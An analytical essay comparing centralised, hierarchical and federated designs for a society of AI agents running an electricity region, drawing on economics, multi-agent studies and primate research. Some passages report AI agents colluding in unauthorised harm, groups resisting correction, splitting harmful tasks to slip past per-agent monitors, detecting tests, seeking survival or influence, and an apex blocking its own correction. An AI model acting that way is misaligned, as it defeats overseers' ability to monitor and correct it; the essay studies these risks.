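*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes. It compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several units can approve it. Reviewers in both sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones.

Suppose each reviewer approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and reviewers err independently. If both of two reviewers must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either can approve alone, a project fails only when both reject it, so a good one passes with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

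The better rule depends on the stakes. If good and bad projects are equally common, requiring both approvals is better whenever a bad project does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a good one does good. One approval may be enough to reschedule a wind farm's repairs, but an order that could cut off a hospital should need at least two.

The same arithmetic applies to the region's three designs. In a strict hierarchy, a worker needs its supervisor, its manager and the top agent to approve a proposal. In the federation, it needs approval from 7 of the 10 bloc heads.

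| Who must approve | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One apex agent | 80% | 30% |
| Supervisor, manager and top agent | 51% | 3% |
| 7 of 10 heads, with independent errors | 88% | 1% |
| 7 of 10 heads, when all err together | 80% | 30% |

When errors are independent, the council does better than the hierarchy on both counts, because three heads can be wrong without changing the result. The hierarchy rejects almost half of all good proposals, because any one of three agents can block them.

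The council also does far more work, because all ten heads review every proposal. The hierarchy averages 2.4 reviews for a good proposal and 1.4 for a bad one, because a rejected proposal goes no further. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost, and works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require.

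A single agent at the top could get the same protection by asking ten advisers and doing whatever seven of them recommend. The council's accuracy comes from its ten separate judgements, and would be the same if its heads had no authority.

A top agent's judgement has its widest effect when the agent appoints others who will make later decisions. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. In the electricity hierarchy, the top agent fills all ten posts, so depending on its judgement, all ten appointments can be good or all ten bad. If ten blocs choose their own heads, some will probably choose badly, but all ten are unlikely to do so at once.

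### Why copies make the same mistakes

Ten heads that always err together are no more reliable than one. Even occasional shared errors let many more bad proposals through. If the heads judge independently nine times out of ten and all give the same answer the tenth time, the council passes about 4% of bad proposals, nearly four times as many as it would if they always judged independently.

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data in the same way and so share the same gaps and misconceptions. Their answers vary a little with chance and different inputs, but asking a copy again doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

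Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, random guessers would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a region that picks the ten best models for its council may get ten that tend to make the same mistakes.

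*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) offers weaker evidence that this happens across companies. In an exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, and all four models tested missed the same six questions. One of the comparisons rested on only 12 shared failures and wasn't statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that agreement between two companies' models isn't proof that they are right.

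A society could measure shared errors before choosing its council. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which two models each answer a question five times, giving 25 pairs of answers. The score is the share of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, leaving out pairs where both are right. Unlike a count of disagreements, this score measures the errors that a vote can't correct.

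Using different models can lower the average ability of the heads, because some models will be weaker. Suppose ten heads that err independently each approve good proposals with probability 0.7 and bad ones with probability 0.4. If seven votes are required, their council passes 65% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. Ten copies of a stronger model that always err together pass 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. The weaker council is the better choice if bad decisions are the main danger, but the copies may be better if inaction is.

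### Errors in teams of AI agents

The arithmetic leaves out what happens when agents build on each other's work, so that one agent's mistake becomes another's starting point. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest controlled comparison of this with language-model agents. They tested five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does everything.

- Independent: several agents work alone, and another step joins their outputs without comparing them.

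- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the task, checks the results and combines them.

- Decentralised: all the agents exchange messages and debate until they reach a joint answer.

- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send some messages to each other.

The researchers tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. They kept the prompts, tools and total amount of computation the same throughout, so the members of a team had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone.

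The best arrangement varied greatly with the task. The table gives the change in each team's average success rate relative to a single agent's.

| Task | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

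On the sixth benchmark, which involved typing commands into a computer, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent, while independent teams did 1.7% better. Across all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. But in the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the last, and teams used their budget on messages about recipes and inventories that any agent could have looked up immediately.

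In the study's best-known result, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to checking. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before it enters the final answer, and agents in a debate can challenge each other, but nobody checks the work of an independent team.

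These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra computation coordination failures caused, so they don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents. Centralised teams failed 54%, about the same as single agents. The independent teams were also a weak baseline, because they had no way of comparing their answers, not even a simple vote.

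Checking had a clearer effect on particular kinds of error. In independent teams, agents omitted previously established facts in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised ones. A society that mixes two designs may similarly lose some of the benefit because agents are confused about who is in charge.

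Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict how well a configuration would do. It explained about 37% of the variation among configurations held back from the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). It picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, while a random choice would have been right 20% of the time. But a simpler formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own once the formula included the other measures of coordination. The most reliable finding was that extra agents bring little benefit, or do harm, once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks.

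The experiments support having somebody check the work, but they don't show whether one agent or a council should do it. Decentralised teams had a slightly higher average success rate than centralised ones (47.7% against 46.3%). Like Cursor's swarms, these teams had one owner and no competing interests, so the experiments didn't test a federation. Most teams had three or four agents, and the largest had nine.

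In a smaller test on web research, centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. Part of the centralised teams' loss came from replacing strong agents with weaker ones. In all three companies' model families, centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. Cursor's swarms had left open which arrangement works better, but one benchmark is too little to settle that for an apex.

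Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment yet. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a related result, that larger teams were no more consistent from one run to the next. It suggests that adding agents gives errors more chances to spread, and that a checking agent is useless if it never sends anything back. It therefore recommends checkers that look for faults over checkers that try to be cooperative. Banu (2026) offers theoretical support, though far from a replication, in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, which derives theorems about error amplification and finds their predictions broadly consistent with published benchmarks.

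### A crawler that loses its suckers

Central control can cope better than distributed control with the loss of ordinary parts, although engineers often object that it creates a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole system. *Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) simulates a crawler inspired by the octopus, with 12 suckers in a line and springs between them. A wave of contraction runs along the springs automatically, and the crawler learns by trial and error when each sucker should grip the ground.

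In the distributed version, each sucker decided alone and knew only whether the springs beside it were stretched or compressed. In the fully centralised version, one controller knew the state of all 11 springs and decided for all 12 suckers. Versions in between included one with two controllers, each deciding for six suckers.

In the next test, some suckers failed, gripping or letting go at random, and the others could not learn new behaviour in response. When one randomly chosen sucker failed at each moment, the centralised crawlers lost less than 10% of their speed and the distributed ones about 20%. The sucker at the head mattered most. When it failed permanently, fully distributed crawlers lost 60% of their speed, while the crawler with two controllers lost less than 20%.

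Gagliardi and Seminara explain that a controller uses several suckers at a time, so each matters less. The controller also responds to the state of the whole group. Likewise, an apex that can see the entire electricity region may work around a dead battery more easily than neighbours who can see only their own lines.

Under full centralisation, the single controller had to learn a table with over 8 million entries, one for each combination of spring states and grips, and training failed for crawlers with more than 15 suckers. With two controllers, each table had about 2,000 entries, and the crawler was almost as fast as with one.

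However, only the suckers, which are the workers in this design, failed in these simulations. The researchers never disabled a controller, so the usual objection that the top is a single point of failure may still be right.

### Losing the top, a manager or a bloc head

Suppose the top agent fails at six o'clock on the cold evening. In the centralised design, all 1,000 workers still have their last orders, but after a few minutes these suit the region less and less. No other agent has the figure for the region's total shortage or the authority to act on it.

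If the top agent in the hierarchy fails, the ten managers can keep balancing their own districts, but nobody can move power between districts if the top agent reserved that decision for itself. One of the managers could step in, but the top agent needs to have named it as deputy beforehand, because the managers have equal rank and draw their authority from the top agent.

Losing one manager cuts off 10 supervisors and 100 workers. The top agent can appoint a replacement and, in the meantime, read the supervisors' totals itself. It would otherwise be idle while the other managers add up their own supervisors' totals, so it would have the region's total after 29 steps instead of 30. However, the top agent would need to communicate directly with the supervisors, which a strict hierarchy forbids.

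The loss of a bloc head also cuts off 100 workers, but the council can't appoint a successor, because the bloc owns that authority. The council meanwhile needs seven votes from the nine heads that remain. If each head still approves good proposals with probability 0.8, the council becomes steadily more reluctant to act:

| Heads still working | Good proposals passed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 88% |
| 9 | 74% |
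| 8 | 50% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 6 | None |

A council in this state passes hardly any bad proposals either. It fails by doing nothing, which is harmless when it is deciding next year's battery reserve but dangerous when a blackout is spreading.

Failures also differ in how many workers they reach at once. Suppose each agent is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. In the centralised design, if the apex deals with its workers directly, a worker is cut off from the apex 1% of the time. In the hierarchy the figure is about 3%, because a supervisor, a manager and the top agent must all be working. In the federation it is about 2%, because the supervisor and the bloc head must both be working and the council almost always has enough members.

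The centralised design thus gives each worker the most reliable connection, but when it fails, every worker is affected at once. The region has no working apex 1% of the time in both the centralised design and the hierarchy, and about two-millionths of the time in the federation. The federation's advantage again depends on its heads failing independently. If all ten run the same software and a fault stops them together 1% of the time, the region is without an apex as often as with a single agent.

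A shared record can make any of these losses less serious. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents never address each other. Each agent writes its finished work to a shared record and searches it for work to build on. Every search returns a limited number of messages, so an agent doesn't have to read more as the group grows. With a small language model, the success rate on web research rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen.

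When one agent failed, the group did about as well as a group with one fewer agent and no failures, because the finished work stayed in the store. Qi and colleagues argue that in systems that send every result through a coordinator, by contrast, losing an agent can easily make the whole system fail.

The electricity region could keep its top agent and still use such a store. If that agent recorded its totals, orders and reasons there, a deputy could take over without collecting 1,000 reports again. The region would still need a way to choose the deputy. The agents in the experiment also had no conflicting interests to settle. The store would need several copies, or it would become a new single point of failure.

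A store can spread mistakes as well as results. The system ranks messages partly by how often later messages cite them, which Qi and colleagues found to be a good guide to quality. But if several agents build on the same wrong message, it will rise in the rankings and more agents will find it. Readers can follow a message's references to check what it rests on, though agents running on the same model may all accept the same bad evidence.

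### When an attacker takes over a part

A subverted agent is more dangerous than a silent one because the others go on believing and obeying it. An attacker who controls the top agent in the centralised or hierarchical design can send orders to the whole region. An attacker who controls one manager can command 100 workers and falsify the figures for a tenth of the region. Controlling a bloc head gives the attacker the same powers over that bloc, plus one vote in the council.

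The council's voting procedure keeps three Byzantine heads from causing contradictory orders, but it protects less well against a single harmful order that everybody obeys. If the three support a harmful proposal and each honest head approves bad proposals with probability 0.3, the proposal has about a 13% chance of getting the four honest votes it still needs. When all ten heads are honest, the chance that it passes is 1%. If the three Byzantine heads instead vote against everything, good proposals pass only 21% of the time, the same as if those heads didn't vote.

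An attacker who wants to control the council outright must take over seven heads. That is much harder than taking over one top agent if the heads run on different models and are maintained by different companies. If the heads are copies of each other, a trick that works on one will probably work on the others.

### Safe members, unsafe groups

Trouble can also arise when no agent has failed and no outsider has interfered. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer worked together in harmful ways that nobody had authorised. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the safety of individual agents often does not carry over to the group.

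Suppose the region has a shared reserve of 100 megawatts, and a safety rule lets each worker draw up to 1 megawatt from it in an emergency. An inspector who tested any one worker would find that it always obeyed the rule. Yet 1,000 workers following the rule could try to draw 1,000 megawatts on the same evening. Each supervisor would see only 10 megawatts leaving, so the danger would be obvious only to someone who added up the power drawn in every district.

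The same gap lets a group carry out a harmful task that its members would refuse. If one agent divides the task into steps that each look innocent, a monitor that checks agents one at a time may not detect the harm. Anderson also cites research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which a group of agents doesn't accept correction even though each member does.

A single apex has the advantage here because it can see the whole pattern. In a federation, each bloc may see only its own part unless the blocs have agreed to share information. But an apex may be prone to the same misconduct as its workers. Anderson argues that when something in a situation leads one copy of a model to misbehave, other copies are likely to do the same, even if none of them has a lasting harmful goal. He therefore recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families.

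Anderson describes two ways misbehaviour could spread. Agents may pick it up from each other's messages, or many agents may react in the same way to something they all read, such as a shared file. Separate blocs could slow the spread through messages by limiting which ones cross their borders. They would do little to prevent shared reactions if all ten blocs used the same software or read the same web pages.

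It is unclear how strongly misbehaviour spreads this way, because the agents that join in may already have been inclined to misbehave. Anderson notes that one study of ideas spreading between agents found the risks easy to reduce for now. He also reports that OpenAI blames part of the problem on training agents to work under an orchestrator, which made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, the obedience that a hierarchy needs from its workers could also lead them to repeat each other's mistakes.

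## How the top gets its decisions carried out

On the cold evening, the region needs 1,000 megawatts and has 900, so the apex decides that every installation must use a tenth less. The region avoids a blackout only if 1,000 agents carry out this decision. Some may misunderstand it, some may have equipment it doesn't suit, and some may prefer to keep their power.

### Williamson's control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control loss, the gap between what a superior wants and what subordinates do, limits how large a firm can grow. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate satisfies. If every handover preserves the same fraction and nothing lost is recovered, the share that survives *n* handovers is *a*ⁿ.

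An order in the centralised design has one handover, from the apex to the worker. In the hierarchy it has three, because it passes through a manager and a supervisor. In the federation, the bloc heads make the decision themselves, which leaves only two handovers below them. But the council has no workers of its own, so each bloc must also consent to carry the decision out. With *a* = 0.9, the designs compare as follows:

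| Design | Handovers | Share of the intent carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 1 | 90% |
| Hierarchical | 3 | 73% |
| Federated, if all ten blocs comply | 2 | 81% |
| Federated, if three outvoted blocs refuse | 2 | 57% |

The federation does as well as the hierarchy if nine of its ten blocs comply.

The figure for the centralised design is on the high side, since an apex that instructs 1,000 workers has less time for each than a supervisor with ten. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) note that removing a layer removes one chance to garble the message but gives each remaining manager more subordinates to look after. The centralised design stays ahead of the hierarchy as long as its direct orders preserve more than 73% of the intent.

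Williamson based his idea partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

These losses limit how large an organisation should grow. If each manager has ten subordinates and *a* is 0.9, another layer multiplies the workforce by ten but the useful work by only nine. The hierarchy's 1,000 workers therefore do as much of what the top wants as 729 perfectly obedient ones would. Each new layer also adds managers to pay, so beyond some number of layers, adding another costs more than it brings in. That number rises with *a*.

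### What copies would and wouldn't cure

Members that are copies of the top agent should have a higher *a*. They share its goal, so they have no reason to shirk, and as software they can forward its messages word for word. If copying raised *a* from 0.9 to 0.99, the hierarchy would carry out 97% of the top's intent.

However, Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates have the same objectives as their superiors. Part of the loss comes from the information passed up to the top. If a summary leaves out the hospital's failing generator, a loyal copy will carry out an order that the top would not have given had it known about the fault.

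Dividing a goal into jobs can distort it too. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of two agencies of the US government. In 2010, the Department of Agriculture ran a campaign to make Americans eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat. Two copies of one AI model might conflict in the same way if one had the job of supporting dairy farmers and the other of preventing heart disease. A copy that manages the coastal district may hoard reserves because its job is to keep the coast supplied. According to Hendrycks, an agent with a delegated task may also pursue its own survival or influence.

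Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that control is bound to collapse, even if the subordinate is honest and obedient. In their simulation, a superior with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers, and gives worse orders. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 decision periods in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when those runs continued for longer.

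The collapse depends on one assumption, that the answers get worse faster than the questions do. In an earlier version of the model, the answers got worse in proportion to the questions, and control rose and fell without collapsing. The researchers found this unrealistic and made the answers deteriorate faster, because experiments show that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. AI agents may not distort messages in this way. An apex could also interrupt the spiral by regularly reading raw data from a few workers, which would show it where its picture of the region was wrong.

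### Orders need checking

If the workers don't share the top's goal, the top has to rely on checks to get its orders obeyed. Suppose a worker saves £10 by ignoring an order to cut its power and loses £100 if a check catches it. It will obey only if the chance of a check is at least 10%, so the region needs about 100 checks for every such order.

In the centralised design, the apex has to make all 100 checks itself. In the hierarchy, each of the 100 supervisors can check one of its ten workers, but the managers then have to make sure that the supervisors do it. In the federation, the blocs check their own workers, and a bloc that voted against the order has little reason to check carefully. The council could instead put a meter on the power line into each district. The meter would show whether the district had cut its 10 megawatts, but not whether it had switched off a swimming pool or a hospital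 to do so.

Checks work best when they are unpredictable. The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss does not limit the size of a firm if employees can't tell when their superior is watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even if Calvo and Wellisz were right, surprise inspections would do nothing about honest misunderstandings.

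An AI agent may also be able to tell when someone is testing it. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which passed emissions tests by installing software that made its cars pollute less during the tests than on the road. An apex has one advantage over a human inspector, since it may be able to examine an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. But Hendrycks warns that neural networks may remain too complex for this to be reliable.

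### Prices and taxes

The top can avoid much of this checking by rewarding agents for doing what it wants. Suppose it needs to cut 100 megawatts from the 1,000 installations, which use 1 megawatt each. Losing that megawatt would do between £0 and £100 of harm, spread evenly across the installations. If every installation gives up a tenth of its power, the total harm is £5,000. If the top instead offers £10 for a megawatt, the 100 installations with the least to lose will accept, and the total harm is only £500. The top doesn't need to know which installations these are.

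But it does need to set the right price. If it offers £5, only 50 installations accept and the region is still 50 megawatts short. It could raise the price and try again, but a blackout could happen before the second round is finished. A price leaves the choice to the members, so an apex that needs a definite amount within seconds should also be able to give orders.

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020), a planner program learnt how to set incentives for agents in a simulated economy by taxing their income, while the agents learnt by trial and error how best to behave. All the agents faced the same tax rates and brackets. The planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with a prominent method by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

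Training the two sides together was difficult because each kept changing the conditions in which the other was learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the researchers had the agents adapt to random taxes before the planner began to learn. They also kept the planner from settling too early on one tax schedule, so that the agents experienced a wide range of rates. An electricity apex that changed its prices faster than the workers could learn from them would face the same instability.

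A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), tested the planner in one-step economies, for which theory gives the best tax, and the planner found that tax. In more complex economies, it achieved higher total welfare than the standard taxes, even though some agents learnt to exploit the tax rules.

These results predate the present generation of AI agents. The 2026 survey notes that the planner's advantage depends on how the researchers measured social welfare, and that the agents could respond only in ways the simulation allowed. Real agents might leave the region or tamper with their meters. A single apex can choose its own measure of welfare, while a council would have to agree on one.

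Incentives can also reward the wrong thing. Hendrycks retells an anecdote about colonial Delhi, where the government paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. When the government cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes. If battery owners earned most of their money during shortages, they would likewise have a reason to let shortages happen.

### A macaque group without its police

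Policing requires less of the top than orders or incentives, because the police act only when a conflict breaks out. Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, studied what policing does for a group by removing the police from a group of 84 pigtailed macaques at a research centre in Georgia, USA. Three powerful males did much of the policing. They often broke up fights without taking sides, and sometimes just by walking up to the animals involved.

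Over 20 weeks in 1998, the researchers shut these males indoors for ten hours at a time, on a randomly chosen day every two weeks. The group could still see and hear the males, but the males could hardly intervene. The researchers watched the group for 78 hours on those days and for 156 hours on days when the males were present.

| Measure | Males present | Males shut away |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per hour | 7.1 | 7.3 |
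| Conflicts followed by friendly contact | 25% | 17% |
| Average intensity of aggression by animals intervening in a fight | 3.13 | 3.57 |
| Average intensity of aggression redirected at another animal | 2.47 | 3.08 |

The number of conflicts hardly changed, but they became rougher. The macaques joined in each other's attacks more often, bit more, and groomed and played less. No other animal took over the policing. Nothing similar happened when a low-ranking female left the group because of illness, so the cause wasn't simply that an animal was missing.

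The police had this effect even though the group's members intervened effectively in fewer than 20% of fights. The mere presence of the police apparently changed how others behaved. Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) analysed the experiment again in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* and found that, without the police, the macaques had fewer grooming and play partners and formed tighter cliques. In a society of AI agents, good policing might similarly make members more willing to trade with strangers.

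This was one captive group, and the males were never away for longer than ten hours, so another animal might have taken over during a longer absence. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* points out that the policing depended on a few animals that the others recognised as much more powerful, and suggests that policing may stabilise only societies with a similar distribution of power.

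*Policing in Nonhuman Primates* found that high-ranking rhesus macaques police others, although Flack and de Waal had predicted they wouldn't because power in their groups was too evenly spread. The study counted 440 impartial interventions across seven groups, and another 575 in which an animal took sides in a way that seemed to help keep the peace. Policing was associated with less conflict in the group, but the study didn't remove the animals that policed to test whether they were the cause.

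In the electricity region, a policing agent could watch for two districts that claim the same power line and disconnect whichever one broke the rules. It wouldn't have to know how either district runs its equipment. It could stop a dispute over a battery, but couldn't get anyone to charge the battery beforehand. It would also have to be able to make both districts back down. The top agent in a hierarchy can do this if its managers obey it, but a council of equal blocs can do it only if the blocs give it control of something like the switches between districts.

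### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

Weaker agents can also police stronger ones by acting together. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will need to do this because natural selection will favour selfish ones. People keep and copy the AI systems that compete best. In a population of generous agents, one that exploits the others does better, so agents like it spread. Training each agent to behave well would not be enough if competition then rewarded those that behaved badly.

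Hendrycks proposes as a remedy an AI Leviathan, a group of AIs that cooperate to stop any member or outsider from exploiting the rest. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state to which people give up power in return for protection. Hendrycks takes the mechanism from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In many animal groups the strongest male dominates, but humans can band together against a would-be tyrant, and weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

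The Leviathan most resembles the federated design, because its power comes from its members. It works only if no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. If one bloc owned 60% of the region's batteries, the other nine might be unable to discipline it. Hendrycks notes that wealth and power among humans are often extremely concentrated, and expects a Leviathan to be less effective if the same is true of AIs. Weapons that work against very robust AIs may also be hard to find.

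Hendrycks's most serious warning is that the agents could use their ability to cooperate against humans. He therefore wants the members of an AI Leviathan to need humans in some way, so that it can't be fully independent of people. He compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90% of the organic material they produce. But humans may have little to offer advanced AIs, so designers would have to create the dependence artificially, and selection would favour agents that escaped it. He thinks a group of AIs with different goals could still plausibly be less dangerous than one powerful AI.

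Hendrycks's case for the Leviathan rests on an analogy with human groups, and he offers no experiment to support it. The pressure towards selfishness also depends on who decides which agents to copy. A single apex with that power could weaken the pressure by copying cooperative agents. However, it might select agents that only look cooperative when it checks them, much as Volkswagen's cars looked clean in emissions tests.

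Each member also has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. If each of the other nine loses some trade by cutting off a cheating bloc, each would prefer that the other eight do it. The members could agree in advance to share the losses, but they would have to enforce that agreement too.

### Rules without a ruler

Markets can coordinate agents without an enforcer that gives orders. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. For instance, two people's assistants might both try to book the same holiday flat. One could give way in return for a special currency from the other, and spend it on something its own user cares about more.

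Such a market moves too fast for people to supervise. In the flash crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading was probably to blame. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards in place before trading starts. They suggest partly separating the agents' markets from the human economy, for example through the special currency, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they propose market design as the first of four layers of defence, followed by the safety of individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. They propose this partly because central oversight of a large society of agents may be impossible.

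Agents will follow some rules without enforcement if breaking them would damage their reputation. Suppose an agent running a battery earns £10 from each honest trade, and each trade leads to another with probability *δ*. If cheating would end all its future trade, staying honest is worth an expected 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*) pounds in later earnings. An agent that could gain £50 by breaking a promise will therefore keep it only if *δ* is at least about 83%. In a severe shortage, when cheating might bring in £500, *δ* would have to be at least about 98%. Reputation is therefore least effective on the evenings when the region most needs power from its batteries.

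An AI agent that has cheated may also be able to return under a new name. To prevent this, the market needs someone to issue credentials that prove who an agent is. It also needs audits, or records that let others trace who did what, and someone to read them.

Some enforcement can run automatically. A circuit breaker like those on stock exchanges halts trading when prices move too fast, just as switches on the power grid disconnect customers when the frequency falls. The members only have to agree on the trigger beforehand. *Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes that people approve agents' financial transactions and other outputs before they affect the real world. That may be practical for a contract to build a wind farm, but not for thousands of trades a second.

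Good rules don't guarantee fair results either. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If agents negotiate thousands of times a day, small differences in ability could add up to large differences in wealth, and the richest might then be able to ignore the rules.

Even agreeing to have rules can be difficult. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single party controls how separate the agents' economy is from the human one, because this depends on what everyone does. Any company that lets its agents trade freely outside the protected market may gain an advantage over those that don't.

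A market can handle most trades without a central authority, but someone still has to decide whose credentials to revoke, when trading may resume after a halt, and what to do about a member that ignores these decisions. Whoever can make these decisions binding on all members is the top of the market, even if they rarely act.

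## Who can check, correct or replace the top

Suppose the region's top agent can disconnect any installation that disobeys it in a shortage. This ability stops battery owners from hoarding electricity. But if the top agent misreads a report and orders a power cut that would shut down a hospital, it can also disconnect the agents that refuse. Bostrom's singleton has this problem by definition, because it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including an attempt to correct it.

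An apex can also be too weak. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005) starts from political scientist William Riker's point that the centre of a federation needs enough authority to provide common services and police its members, but not so much that it takes over all public authority.

A top that nobody can correct may not stay secure for long. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) opens with Edmund Burke's remark that a state "without the means of some change" has no means of preserving itself. If the region's top agent keeps cutting off hospitals and nobody can make it stop, more and more people will want to get rid of it.

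### Five means of accountability

Others can hold an apex to account by choosing it, inspecting it, blocking its decisions, removing it or leaving. The three designs give these powers to different parties:

| Means | Centralised | Hierarchical | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The apex's owners | The top agent's owners | Each bloc, for its own head |
| Inspection | Outsiders, if they get the workers' reports too | Outsiders, and each manager for its own district | Each head, for its own bloc and the council's votes |
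| Veto | Nobody | Nobody, though managers can work slowly | Any 4 blocs |
| Removal | The owners | The owners | Each bloc, for its own head; 7 blocs, for an official of the council |
| Exit | An installation that can run alone | A district, if its manager breaks with the top | A bloc, on terms agreed beforehand |

Owners lose the power to appoint the apex once it chooses its own successor or designs its next version. A council could similarly take the power to appoint from the blocs by requiring its approval for every new head.

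Inspection fails if the apex keeps the only record of what it did. The centralised design is the most exposed to this, because each worker knows about one installation and only the apex has read all 1,000 reports. A worker that loses power can't tell whether the apex did this to save a hospital or by mistake. Sending a copy of every report to an inspector that doesn't answer to the apex would fix this, but the inspector would need enough readers to make sense of the reports.

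Agents with a veto cannot stop the apex if it can act without them, for instance by operating a bloc's substations remotely. Owners can also fail to remove an apex even when they have every legal right to do so. If only the present apex can run the grid, dismissing it on a cold evening could cause the blackout the owners fear.

Whether a member can leave depends on how much it would lose by leaving. In a 1997 draft with the same title as the 2005 article, de Figueiredo and Weingast find that the centre can take more from its members when they would lose more by leaving, and that it takes more from some members than from others. A district with its own power stations can make a credible threat to leave that a district importing half its electricity can't. They also assume that a centre which provides more is harder to leave. A shared grid fits this assumption well, since the lines that make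 the federation worth joining also make its members dependent on it. But a centre can still take so much that members no longer gain from the federal bargain, as *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* suggests happened in modern Russia, where the centre was too strong.

### Weingast's model

These powers matter only if somebody uses them, and few agents will want to challenge the top alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among those the ruler could wrong. He argues that limits on a ruler last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that respecting them is in the ruler's own interest.

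Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to his game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. Applied to the region, a top agent can take power from the coastal district, the northern district or both. Each district it takes power from loses 6 units, but the top agent gains only 3 because the rest is wasted. Each district then decides whether to resist, and a district that resists loses something whether or not it succeeds. The top agent fails only if both districts resist.

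If the top agent takes from both the coast and the north, they have a common reason to resist. Taking only from the coast and giving the north 1 of the 3 units is safer for the top agent. In a single round, a north that cares only about itself will accept, and the coast won't resist because it would be resisting alone.

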